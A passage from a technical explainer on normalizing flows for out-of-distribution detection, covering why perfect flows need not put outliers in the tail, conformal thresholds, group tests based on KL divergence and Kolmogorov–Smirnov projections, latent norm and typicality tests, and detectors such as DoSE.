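Maximum likelihood training can't distinguish the two flows, even with unlimited data, because both are perfect and so assign each input its true density in the original coordinates. Suppose f sends the inlier to (0, 0) and the other flow sends it to (3, 0). The inlier's latent log-density is 4.5 lower under the other flow, but its volume term is 4.5 higher, because h stretches area 90-fold there and log 90 is about 4.5. The two flows have the same loss at every input where the volume term exists, which is every input outside a set of probability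 zero.

The swap therefore defeats scores that use only the latent vector, such as the latent density and the latent norm. It doesn't affect the data density, which includes the volume term. But a developer who discards that term and treats the latent vectors as a new representation has no protection against the swap. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that knowing both the target distribution and the data density is not enough to control the density each point receives in a learned representation.

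### The same freedom in independent component analysis

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to recover independent signals from their mixtures. In the standard example, several people talk at once and several microphones each record a blend of the voices. Researchers use independent component analysis (ICA) to look for a transformation of the recordings whose outputs are statistically independent, and hope that these outputs are the original voices.

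*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the mixing is linear, the method recovers the signals up to their order and scale as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. If two or more are Gaussian, the method can't recover those signals, because rotating independent standard Gaussians gives independent standard Gaussians again.

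Nonlinear mixing removes the guarantee for other signals as well. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the absurd consequence that x₁, a raw recording of everyone talking at once, would count as one of the independent components. For any other recorded variable x₂, the cumulative probability of x₂ given x₁ is a function of both variables that is independent of x₁, because it is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁.

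A flow with a standard Gaussian target solves the same formal problem as ICA, because the coordinates of its latent vectors are independent. Its solution isn't unique either, so an input's distance from the centre may be unrelated to whether it is normal, just as the outputs of ICA may not be the voices.

The twist also comes from this field. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with a construction that rotates a ball inside the unit cube by an angle that varies smoothly with the radius. The ball in that construction has to fit inside the cube without being stretched. Le Lan and Dinh's proof adds a stretch, which lets a single twist swap any two interior points.

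Le Lan and Dinh also present their result as a complement to a theorem about disentangled representations, in which each latent coordinate is meant to capture one meaningful property of the input, such as an object's colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the distribution of the data isn't enough to identify such a representation. For any target distribution with two or more independent coordinates, they constructed infinitely many maps that preserve the distribution but make every new coordinate change when any one of the old coordinates does.

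Their recipe converts each coordinate to a standard Gaussian, applies a rotation or reflection whose matrix contains no zeros, and converts back. If the target is already Gaussian, the conversions change nothing, so the map is just the matrix. One of their matrices in two dimensions has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). It sends (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.8), which mixes the coordinates but keeps the length at 3. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to interpret individual latent coordinates, but it doesn't affect a detector that uses only the length of a Gaussian latent vector. Such a detector fails because of maps like the twist, which change lengths.

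With other targets, the recipe can also move a point to where the target density is different. Suppose the target has two independent Laplace coordinates, each with density ½ exp(−|u|). With a 45-degree rotation, the recipe sends the point (5, 0) to about (2.9, 2.9), where the density is less than half as high.

### Moving many points at once

Testing on many examples may not expose a bad map, because a map can preserve volume while rearranging any finite number of points, not just one pair. Michor and Vizman prove this in *n-Transitivity of Certain Diffeomorphism Groups* for connected spaces of two or more dimensions with a smooth measure of volume. For any n distinct starting points and any n distinct destinations in such a space, there is a smooth, invertible, volume-preserving map that sends each starting point to its destination and moves nothing outside some bounded region.

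The theorem allows any smooth, positive measure of volume, including Gaussian probability. With that choice, the maps preserve the Gaussian directly, without going to the unit cube and back. They are also smooth everywhere, whereas Le Lan and Dinh's twist has a kink at the edge of the ball.

Michor and Vizman first combine volume-preserving flows to move all n points slightly, each in any direction and independently of the others. In two or more dimensions, n distinct points can move gradually from any arrangement to any other without colliding, so a series of these small moves can reach every arrangement. On a line, the points can't pass one another, which also shows why one dimension is different.

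Suppose a test set contains 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers, and a perfect flow maps them to 2,000 distinct latent vectors. By the theorem, another perfect flow puts all the inliers close to the centre and all the outliers far away, so the latent density has an AUROC of 1. A third does the opposite, which gives an AUROC of 0. All three flows match the target exactly and have the same likelihood on every dataset. Matching the target therefore isn't enough to produce a good AUROC, and a good AUROC on a test set is evidence about the particular map that training produced.

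### Restrictions that rule out the swap

Flows with fixed volume terms lack this freedom. If a map preserves both ordinary volume and the target distribution, it must send each point to another point of equal density. With a Gaussian target, it can move points only around spheres centred on the origin. Two perfect flows of this kind therefore give each input a latent vector of the same length, though the vectors may point in different directions. Buchholz and colleagues note that a volume-preserving map always sends the point of highest density to the point of highest density. They also prove that there are infinitely many such maps, so the latent coordinates are still not unique.

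A flow with a constant volume term can't turn every data distribution into a Gaussian. For example, it can't transform a uniform distribution into one, because it maps any uniform density to another uniform density. Even when such a flow produces a Gaussian, its ranking of inputs depends on the coordinates used to represent them.

Gresele and colleagues propose a different restriction for ICA. When the model maps latent vectors back to inputs, small changes in different latent coordinates must move the input in perpendicular directions. Buchholz and colleagues prove that gradually applying a radius-dependent twist to such a map breaks this condition. They conjecture that the condition usually leaves essentially one solution. Even a unique solution might not put outliers in the tail, because the condition doesn't refer to outliers.

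### How far the result reaches

A neural network is unlikely to learn Le Lan and Dinh's particular map. In the Gaussian example, the twist makes about 125 full turns at the centre of the disc. Near the edge, the map moves neighbouring points far apart. In the unit square, the highest point of the ellipse stays where it is, but a point two millionths below it makes a quarter turn and ends up about a quarter of the square's width away.

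The 125 turns come from this particular formula and aren't needed for the swap. Turning everything within r₀ by exactly half a turn would also swap the points, but the rotation would still have to fall from half a turn to zero within a ring 0.001 wide.

Some stretching, however, is unavoidable. If a smooth distribution-preserving map h sends x to h(x), the change-of-variables formula requires

|det J(x)| = p(x) / p(h(x))

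where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Every such map that sends (0, 0) to (3, 0) must therefore stretch area 90-fold around the origin, or about 9.5-fold per direction on average. That seems to favour the developer, since trained networks often vary more gently. But the requirement weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With 3,072 coordinates, moving a typical latent vector out to length 60, well past the density score's 95% cut-off, requires a volume factor of e²⁶⁴. That sounds impossible but amounts to stretching each direction by only about 9%. This calculation doesn't prove that a gentle map exists, only that the determinant doesn't rule one out.

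The proposition shows that some perfect maps are bad, but it doesn't show how likely training is to find one. The choice of architecture and training method may well favour better maps. Locatello and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorem. Real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit, but the developer then relies on assumptions about the model and the data. They argue that researchers should state those assumptions openly.

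The target also limits even the worst map, because a distribution-preserving map can exchange two regions only if they hold the same probability. The disc of radius 0.5 around the origin holds 11.8% of a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the disc of the same size around (3, 0) holds only 0.17%, so the map can't exchange them. It could exchange the disc around (3, 0) with a disc of radius 0.058 around the origin, which also holds 0.17%. Most normal data therefore can't end up in the tail, but this limit does little to keep outliers out of the centre. Outliers usually occupy a region that has very little probability under the distribution of normal data, so a bad map needs to displace only an equally small share of the inliers to make room for them.

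## What matching the target does guarantee: false-alarm rates and tests on groups

A map that sends normal data exactly to its target can still put any particular outlier at the centre. However, an exact match does fix how often a detector raises false alarms. Choose a region A of the latent space in advance, let α be its probability under the target, and flag every input whose latent vector lands in A. If X is a random inlier, f(X) follows the target, so

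P(false alarm) = P(f(X) ∈ A) = α

The proof uses only the distribution of f's output, so f doesn't have to be invertible or smooth, and A can have any shape. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, the density score flags 5% of inliers both before and after the swap, although the two sets of flagged inliers differ slightly.

An inlier here means an input drawn from the training distribution. If a developer trains on summer photographs and also wants to accept winter ones, the guarantee doesn't cover the winter photographs.

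### Detection rates from 0 to 1

Rolling a twenty-sided die for each input and flagging the input on a 1 also gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it detects only 5% of outliers, which makes it useless. An exact match to the target doesn't guarantee a better detection rate, because it fixes only the share of inliers that land in A, not the share of outliers.

Michor and Vizman's theorem implies that a perfect flow can map any number of the outliers in a test set into the flagged region. With 1,000 distinct outliers, the detection rate can therefore be any multiple of 0.1% from 0 to 100%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

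Overlap between inliers and outliers can cap the detection rate. If the density of outliers is never more than four times the density of inliers, a region that holds 5% of the inliers holds at most 20% of the outliers, regardless of the map. This density bound doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate, because all the outliers could lie in the region that holds the other 95% of inliers.

A low false-alarm rate also doesn't mean that most flagged inputs are outliers. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 495 false alarms. Even if the detector flags all 100 outliers, only about 17% of its flags are correct. *Beyond Validity* (2026), a paper on the limits of detection power, warns that a high share of false discoveries can divert scarce resources to unnecessary follow-up.

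### When the map misses the target

Trained flows match their targets only approximately, and in high dimensions small errors can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. With 3,072 coordinates, a density score set for a 5% false-alarm rate flags latent vectors longer than about 56.6. If each coordinate of the inliers' latent vectors has a standard deviation of 1.02 instead of 1, that cut-off flags about 47% of inliers. At 1.05, it flags about 98%.

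Developers can test how closely the mapped data match the target. *Communicating Likelihoods with Normalising Flows* (2025) compares the squared lengths of latent vectors with the distribution expected for Gaussian vectors. This check would miss vectors that have the right lengths but all point the same way. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025) compares samples from a flow with real data, using either one as the reference. Passing such a test never proves that the match is exact.

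A more reliable approach is to set the threshold with inliers kept out of training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a rule that works with any anomaly score. Given n held-out inliers, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inliers that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. To see why this works, suppose x is an inlier and there are no ties. Then x and the n held-out inliers are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, and x is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 99 held-out inliers and α = 5%, the detector flags x only if it has one of the five highest scores out of 100, which happens with probability 5%.

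The argument doesn't depend on a target distribution, a density or the quality of the map. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents software for this method, describes the guarantee as largely independent of the scoring model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a detector that tests the coordinates of one latent vector as if they were many samples. The authors expect that with a poorer flow it would miss more outliers but not raise more false alarms.

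The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, but a developer usually has only one. With 99 held-out inliers, the actual false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more cautious p-values, which are valid for at least a chosen share of developers, say 90%. They find that this stronger guarantee sometimes reduces detection power.

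The held-out data must also be clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that the effect of outliers in this data depends on their scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out inputs are outliers, and the detector's threshold is set so that the top 5%, or 50 inputs, score above it. If the outliers have the highest scores, the threshold falls among them and the detector flags almost no inliers. If a bad map gives the outliers the lowest scores, the top 50 are all inliers, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 5.6%. Contamination usually makes the detector flag too few inputs, but it can break the guarantee when the map ranks outliers as more normal than inliers.

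### Two populations stay different

An invertible map also guarantees something about outliers, provided one considers a whole population of them. Let p be the density of normal data and q the density of the outliers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx

The average of log(q/p) over the outliers is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse doesn't change this average. The map divides both densities at x by the same number, |det J(x)|, which cancels in the ratio q/p, and it preserves the probability of every region.

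If f sends normal data exactly to the target, then

KL(outliers' latent distribution ‖ target) = KL(q‖p)

For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at (1, 1) has a divergence of 1 from the standard Gaussian, and no map of this kind can change that. The same cancellation occurs for every f-divergence, a family of measures based on the ratio of two densities. A population of outliers that differs from the training data must therefore differ from the target in latent space.

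A bad map can make each outlier look normal, but a test on a group of outliers can still detect them. Suppose a flow maps the normal data perfectly to a two-dimensional standard Gaussian but sends every outlier to within 0.5 of the centre. A detector that scores points one at a time by latent density accepts all the outliers. But only 11.8% of Gaussian draws land that close, and the chance that ten independent draws all do is about one in two billion. A test on ten outliers together can therefore easily show that they didn't come from the target.

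The argument needs more care when the flow is imperfect. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, assume that the outliers are far from the inliers and that training has brought the inliers close to the target. These assumptions alone don't imply that the outliers are far from the target, because KL divergence isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Zhang and colleagues prove weaker versions of both properties for Gaussians, with bounds that don't depend on the number of dimensions.

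They then test whether real latent vectors look Gaussian. The latent vectors of inliers did, and so did those of most outlier datasets whose pixels varied no more than the training data's. The latent vectors of outlier datasets with more varied pixels did not, and for these the argument depends on the stronger assumption that the inliers' latent distribution is practically equal to the target.

### Random projections and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

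Knowing that two distributions differ is of little use unless a small sample can show it. Comparing distributions over thousands of coordinates normally takes a great deal of data. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduce the problem to one dimension with this procedure:

1. Map each input in the group to its latent vector.
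2. Choose a random direction and project each latent vector onto it, which gives one number per input.
3. Measure how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results. A high average suggests that the group is anomalous.

The projection works because a standard Gaussian follows a standard normal distribution along every direction. Jiang and colleagues give the example of two coordinates that are each standard normal but have a correlation of 0.8. The data match the target along either axis, but their variance is 0.2 instead of 1 along the diagonal on which one coordinate rises as the other falls. More generally, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues proved that if two distributions differ and their moments don't grow too fast, their projections onto a single random direction almost surely differ too. That theorem concerns full distributions,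 but with small groups, Jiang and colleagues found that averaging over several directions worked slightly better. They used 50 directions for one flow and 100 or 200 for another.

The third step uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Suppose all the projected values in a group lie very close to zero. The share of values below a given point then jumps from 0 to 1 around zero, where the normal distribution function is 0.5, so the KS distance is about 0.5. For five draws from a normal distribution, the KS distance exceeds 0.56 about 5% of the time, so 0.5 wouldn't be conclusive for a group of five. For a group of ten, the cut-off is 0.41, so 0.5 would be significant.

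This is the one-sample version, which assumes that inliers match the target. The two-sample version replaces the normal distribution with the projected latent vectors of the training data, so it can still work when the flow's output doesn't match the target.

Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on two flows, Glow and the earlier RealNVP. The datasets included CelebA (celebrity faces) and LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms). Each group came entirely from one dataset, and the AUROC compares groups instead of single images. Each cell gives the one-sample result followed by the two-sample result.

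| Flow | Trained on | Tested against | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.79 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.55 |
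| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.10 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

With RealNVP, larger groups always helped. CIFAR-10 against LSUN was the hardest of these pairs. Jiang and colleagues found that the two datasets have very similar means and variances at each pixel. Groups of 100 raised the AUROC to 0.97 for the one-sample test and 1.00 for the two-sample test, and groups of more than 200 gave perfect results. Results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, stayed close to guessing.

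The one-sample test failed badly on some of the Glow models, and larger groups made the failures worse. When Glow was trained on house numbers, groups of CIFAR-10 photographs looked closer to the Gaussian target than groups of house numbers did, so more data made the wrong ranking more certain. The two-sample test fixed this case completely, but for CIFAR-10 against LSUN it only raised the AUROC to slightly above chance.

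These figures probably overstate how well the two-sample test works, because Jiang and colleagues chose the amount of training at which it performed best. For Glow on CIFAR-10, this was only two passes through the data. In a separate experiment with a larger Glow model, the two-sample AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.96 after five passes to 0.84 after 200.

The choice of coordinates can also affect how easily a particular test finds a difference between two populations. An invertible map, such as a flow, adds no information and preserves the KL divergence between the populations, but it doesn't preserve an average of KS distances over random projections. Jiang and colleagues ran their two-sample test directly on pixels, with groups of ten. For a detector trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.62 on pixels and 0.98 on RealNVP's latent vectors. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA,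 pixels did slightly better, at 0.96 compared with 0.93 for RealNVP.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the group

Zhang and colleagues estimate the KL divergence itself. They fit a Gaussian to the group's latent vectors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and calculate its divergence from the standard Gaussian in n dimensions:

score = ½ (−log |Σ| + tr Σ + ‖μ‖² − n)

Here |Σ| is the determinant and tr Σ is the sum of the variances. In one dimension, a group with mean 0 and variance 1 scores 0. A variance of 4 gives a score of 0.81, because the trace is large, and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.32, because the determinant is small. The score therefore rises when the latent vectors are either too spread out or too tightly packed.

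If the fitted Gaussian has the true mean and covariance, a high score proves that the population differs from the target, even if the outliers' latent vectors aren't Gaussian. This is because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. A low score doesn't prove that the population matches the target, because a distribution can have the target's mean and covariance but a different shape.

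Σ is hard to estimate. Five latent vectors can't determine a covariance matrix with thousands of rows, and the determinant of the estimate is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the last stage of Glow's output, which has 768 coordinates, and split it into 48 vectors of 16 coordinates each. Five images then supply 240 short vectors, enough to estimate a 16-by-16 matrix. However, the last stage holds only part of the latent vector, so it may not contain a difference that is present in the full vector. The split also treats 48 different parts of an image as draws from one distribution. The theorem about preserved divergence motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

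Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.981 for groups of five images, compared with 0.646 for Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test, on a benchmark that includes images with contrast altered to defeat density scores. On Jiang and colleagues' dataset pairs, Zhang and colleagues' average was 0.091 higher than the two-sample KS test's. They also scored single images by treating one latent vector as many samples, with an average of 0.907. But CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 remained difficult, with an AUROC of around 0.70 even for groups of 200.

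Jiang and colleagues had less success with an earlier version. On RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, they measured an AUROC of 0.29 for groups of five and 0.35 for groups of ten, both worse than guessing. The determinant was unusable for such small groups, so they used only the ‖μ‖² term. In a small group, this term also grows with the spread of the latent vectors, so a tightly packed group of outliers can score lower than a group of inliers. That may explain the result, since Zhang and colleagues found that SVHN images have less dispersed latent vectors than CIFAR-10 images. On Glow, the ‖μ‖² term alone reached 0.96 and 1.00.

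### Group tests since 2025

More recent work has focused on setting the threshold of a group test. The ranking argument for single inputs also works for groups, if a developer holds out whole groups of inliers. With 19 held-out groups, a new group of inliers has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so flagging a new group only when it outscores all 19 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) takes this approach for foundation models that make predictions from tables of data. It defines an in-distribution group as one drawn from the same source as the held-out groups, so it doesn't need to draw a boundary around normal inputs.

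Combining p-values for single inputs is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes they are independent, but p-values computed from the same held-out set are slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues prove that these small correlations add up. If the group is three times as large as the held-out set, and both are large, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 20.5% of the time. Adjusting the cut-off fixes the problem.

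Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the threshold without held-out data. A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones, and each part of the circuit assigns its own probability to an input. Their test averages these probabilities over a group of inputs and measures how far the averages are from their expected values under the model. For suitable circuits, they can calculate the expected values and covariances exactly, which gives an approximate threshold.

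They report better detection than tests based on likelihood, typicality or kernels, on tabular data and handwritten digits. The method currently handles only discrete data, and its distance between two different distributions can be zero if all their averages agree. It also assumes that the trained circuit describes normal data exactly, so a poorly fitted circuit could cause false alarms, as a poorly fitted flow does in the one-sample KS test.

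Monitoring systems use groups too. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tests on overlapping windows of 16, 32 or 64 satellite or aerial images with scores for individual images. Windows suit developers who want to check whether the incoming data have changed, but they must wait for enough images to accumulate.

### From groups to single inputs

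The preserved divergence is defined between two distributions, and a single input doesn't have a distribution. If we treat the input as a distribution with all its probability at one point, its KL divergence from a Gaussian is infinite, whether the input is normal or anomalous. A standard Gaussian also has positive density everywhere, so any single latent vector could have come from it.

Sometimes individual members barely show the difference between two populations. Jiang and colleagues compare two Gaussians with mean zero and variance one in both coordinates. The correlation between the coordinates is 0.5 for inliers and −0.5 for outliers. Scoring points one at a time by density gave an AUROC of only 0.57. The one-sample group test reached 0.67 with groups of 10, 0.77 with groups of 20 and 0.97 with groups of 100.

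A better score for single points would help only a little. Someone who knew both distributions exactly, and expected equal numbers of inliers and outliers, would do best by flagging points whose coordinates have opposite signs. This rule flags two-thirds of the outliers but also a third of the inliers. No map can remove these errors, because they come from the overlap between the two distributions.

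Jiang and colleagues also tried making a group from one image by rotating, cropping and recolouring it. With 40 versions of each image and a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the two-sample test had an AUROC of 0.82 against SVHN but only 0.57 against CelebA and 0.48 against LSUN. Altered copies of one image are not independent draws from a population, so the theory for groups doesn't apply to them.

A group test also cannot reliably find one outlier among normal inputs. Replacing one member of a group of 20 changes the share of projected values below any point, and therefore the KS distance, by at most 0.05. The 5% cut-off for the KS distance with 20 draws is about 0.29, so even an extreme outlier would usually go unnoticed.

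## Judging a single input by its latent vector

A group test can't pick out one outlier among normal inputs, so many detectors judge each input separately. A detector that uses only the latent vector can fail even with a perfect map, as it did in the gap between the clusters at −3 and 3. The failure is more obvious when the clusters are farther apart.

If the two equal clusters are centred at −5 and 5 instead, still with standard deviation 1, the density at x = 0 is about 134,000 times lower than at x = 5. But x = 0 still maps to z = 0, where the latent density is highest, while x = 5 maps to z = 0.67.

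| Input | z | Log latent density | Volume term | Log data density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −0.92 | −12.50 | −13.42 |
| x = 5 | 0.67 | −1.15 | −0.47 | −1.61 |

The volume term holds the missing information, because the map squeezes the interval from −1 to 1 into a latent interval about 0.00008 wide.

In high dimensions, however, normal variation in the log data density can hide the volume term. Suppose each input has 3,071 more coordinates, all independent standard Gaussians that the map leaves unchanged. Moving the first coordinate from 5 to 0 changes the squared latent length by less than 0.5 and lowers the log data density by 11.8. Among normal inputs, these quantities have standard deviations of 78 and about 39, so neither change makes the input look unusual. The volume term alone still does, because it is −12.5 after the move and above −5.2 for about 99.9% of normal inputs.

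### The latent norm and typicality tests in use

Choi, Jang and Alemi devised the latent norm test in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). It scores an image by the gap between the length of its latent vector, ‖z‖, and √D, where D is the number of coordinates. With D = 3,072 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test accepts lengths from about 54.0 to 56.8.

This band is useful only if training has mapped the data to the target distribution. Choi and colleagues found that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, so the calculated band would have rejected many normal images. A developer can avoid these false alarms by setting the threshold with held-out inliers, but the test still fails if the latent vectors of outliers have the same lengths as those of inliers.

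Nalisnick and colleagues compared their typicality test, which uses the data density, with a version of the latent norm test on small groups of images. They set both thresholds to give about 1% false alarms. The datasets included FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), MNIST (handwritten digits), NotMNIST (letters in varied fonts) and ImageNet (a large, varied collection of photographs). Each cell gives the share of outlier groups that the typicality test flagged, followed by the share that the latent norm test flagged.

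| Glow trained on | Tested against | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% / 96% | 69% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% / 9% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% / 87% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 16% |

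Neither test is consistently better. Nalisnick and colleagues were surprised that the latent norm test never flagged groups of MNIST digits, since the two tests are so closely related. They suggest the volume term may add information missing from the latent vector's length.

The typicality test also misses some anomalies. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs log-densities that peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the photographs was closer to the expected value than the average for held-out faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the photographs and keep the faces.

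### Why house numbers land on the shell

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 mapped CIFAR-10 test images to latent vectors with lengths near 55.4, as theory predicts. But the latent vectors of SVHN images also had lengths concentrated around 55.4. The latent norm test had an AUROC of 0.479 at separating the two datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

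Their explanation is that flows send simple images closer to the centre. They measure an image's complexity, C(x), by the size of its losslessly compressed JPEG2000 file divided by its number of pixel values. A blank wall compresses to almost nothing, while random noise hardly compresses at all. Their hypothesis takes the form of an inequality:

(ε² / L²) × (1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

P is the target's probability in a small ball of radius ε around the latent vector, L limits how much the map can stretch distances in that area, and C₁ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so P or L must be large. A ball of fixed size holds more probability where the density is higher, which for a Gaussian means closer to the centre. A larger L allows a larger volume term. A large L could satisfy the inequality without any change in P, so the inequality alone doesn't prove that simple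 images move closer to the centre.

Osada and colleagues therefore tested the idea on images whose complexity they controlled. They made one set by averaging random noise over blocks of pixels, with larger blocks giving simpler images, and another by blurring CIFAR-10 photographs or adding noise to them. In all five flow designs they trained, simpler images had higher latent density, which for the four flows with a Gaussian target means shorter latent vectors. In the three designs with a variable volume term, simpler images also had larger volume terms, which raise the data density just as higher latent density does.

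The latent norm test's results on block-averaged noise fit this account well:

| Block size in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The latent vectors of raw noise lie far outside the shell. As the blocks grow, the vectors get shorter, cross the shell and end up well inside it. The test fails in the middle of this range. With blocks of 4 pixels, the noise images are usually closer to the shell than real photographs are.

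Osada and colleagues think SVHN is another such coincidence. In their view, house numbers should land outside the shell because they are unfamiliar, but their simplicity reduces their norm to about 55.4. The experiments support the effect of simplicity, but the effect of unfamiliarity is harder to test because nobody can measure where a house number would land if it were as complex as a photograph.

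They then fitted a distribution to two numbers per image, complexity and latent density, and flagged images whose pair was unusual. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.91 against SVHN and at least 0.83 against each of eleven other outlier sets. The same approach with another flow, iResNet, gave an AUROC of only 0.11 on noise with 4-pixel blocks. For PixelCNN++, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, combining data density with complexity raised the AUROC against CelebA from 0.14 to 0.76. Complexity is a property of the image itself, so the improvement relies on information that the target distribution doesn't provide.

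### Making an outlier look typical

An outlier doesn't have to land on the shell by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Glow on FashionMNIST, took the latent vectors of images from other datasets, and changed their lengths to the typical value:

z′ = √D × z / ‖z‖

They then ran the flow backwards to turn z′ into an image, which looked similar to the original. So in this flow, changing the latent vector's length hardly changes what the picture shows. The altered image is still an outlier, but it gets a perfect score on the latent norm test. Rescaling only the 768 coordinates from Glow's last stage had much the same effect as rescaling every coordinate.

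Their second manipulation targets the data density. Doubling the contrast of SVHN images made their log-densities under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 coincide with those of CIFAR-10 images. The SVHN images still showed house numbers, but neither a density score nor the typicality test could separate them from the CIFAR-10 images. Adjusting the contrast worked for almost all the dataset pairs they tried.

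The rescaling attack requires running the flow in both directions, but the second failure could happen without an attacker because contrast varies with lighting and camera settings.

### Combining several statistics

A detector that checks several statistics is harder to fool than one that checks a single total. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method, DoSE, that measures how common an input's statistics are among the training data. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many states have the same energy.

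For a flow, DoSE uses the log data density, the log latent density and the volume term. It estimates the distribution of each from training inputs, using a kind of smoothed histogram, and adds the logarithms of the three densities. A low total marks an anomaly. In the example with the empty gap, DoSE would detect the unusual volume term of −12.5 even though the other two statistics look ordinary.

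DoSE evaluates each statistic separately, so it can miss inputs whose individual values are common but whose combination is rare. It also still depends on density. Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with SVHN and examined the images that DoSE and the typicality test ranked as most anomalous. Most were simple CIFAR-10 images, which are inliers.

Choi and colleagues had tried to correct the density differently, by training five models, averaging their log-densities and subtracting the variance between them, so that images on which the models disagreed would look more anomalous. This score did much better than their latent norm test, but later results vary widely. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Osada and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.75, while Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.33 with a newer kind of flow. The newer models disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10's photographs as on SVHN's house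 numbers.

### Signal in the Noise

The detector in "Signal in the Noise", by Bomatter and colleagues, treats the 3,072 coordinates of one latent vector as a large sample and tests that sample instead of using density.

The method uses a continuous flow, which moves points gradually instead of passing them through a stack of invertible layers. Each training step pairs a random noise vector with a training image and picks a point on the straight line between them. Given this point, a neural network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image. Following these predictions from noise produces an image, and following them backwards from an image produces its latent vector.

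The detector then computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures whether the coordinates have the right overall distribution. With the coordinates sorted from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍D₎, it is

A² = −D − Σ [(2i − 1)/D] × [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For genuine Gaussian draws, A² averages about 1 and exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. The vector whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1, which passes the latent norm test, has an A² of about 3,114.

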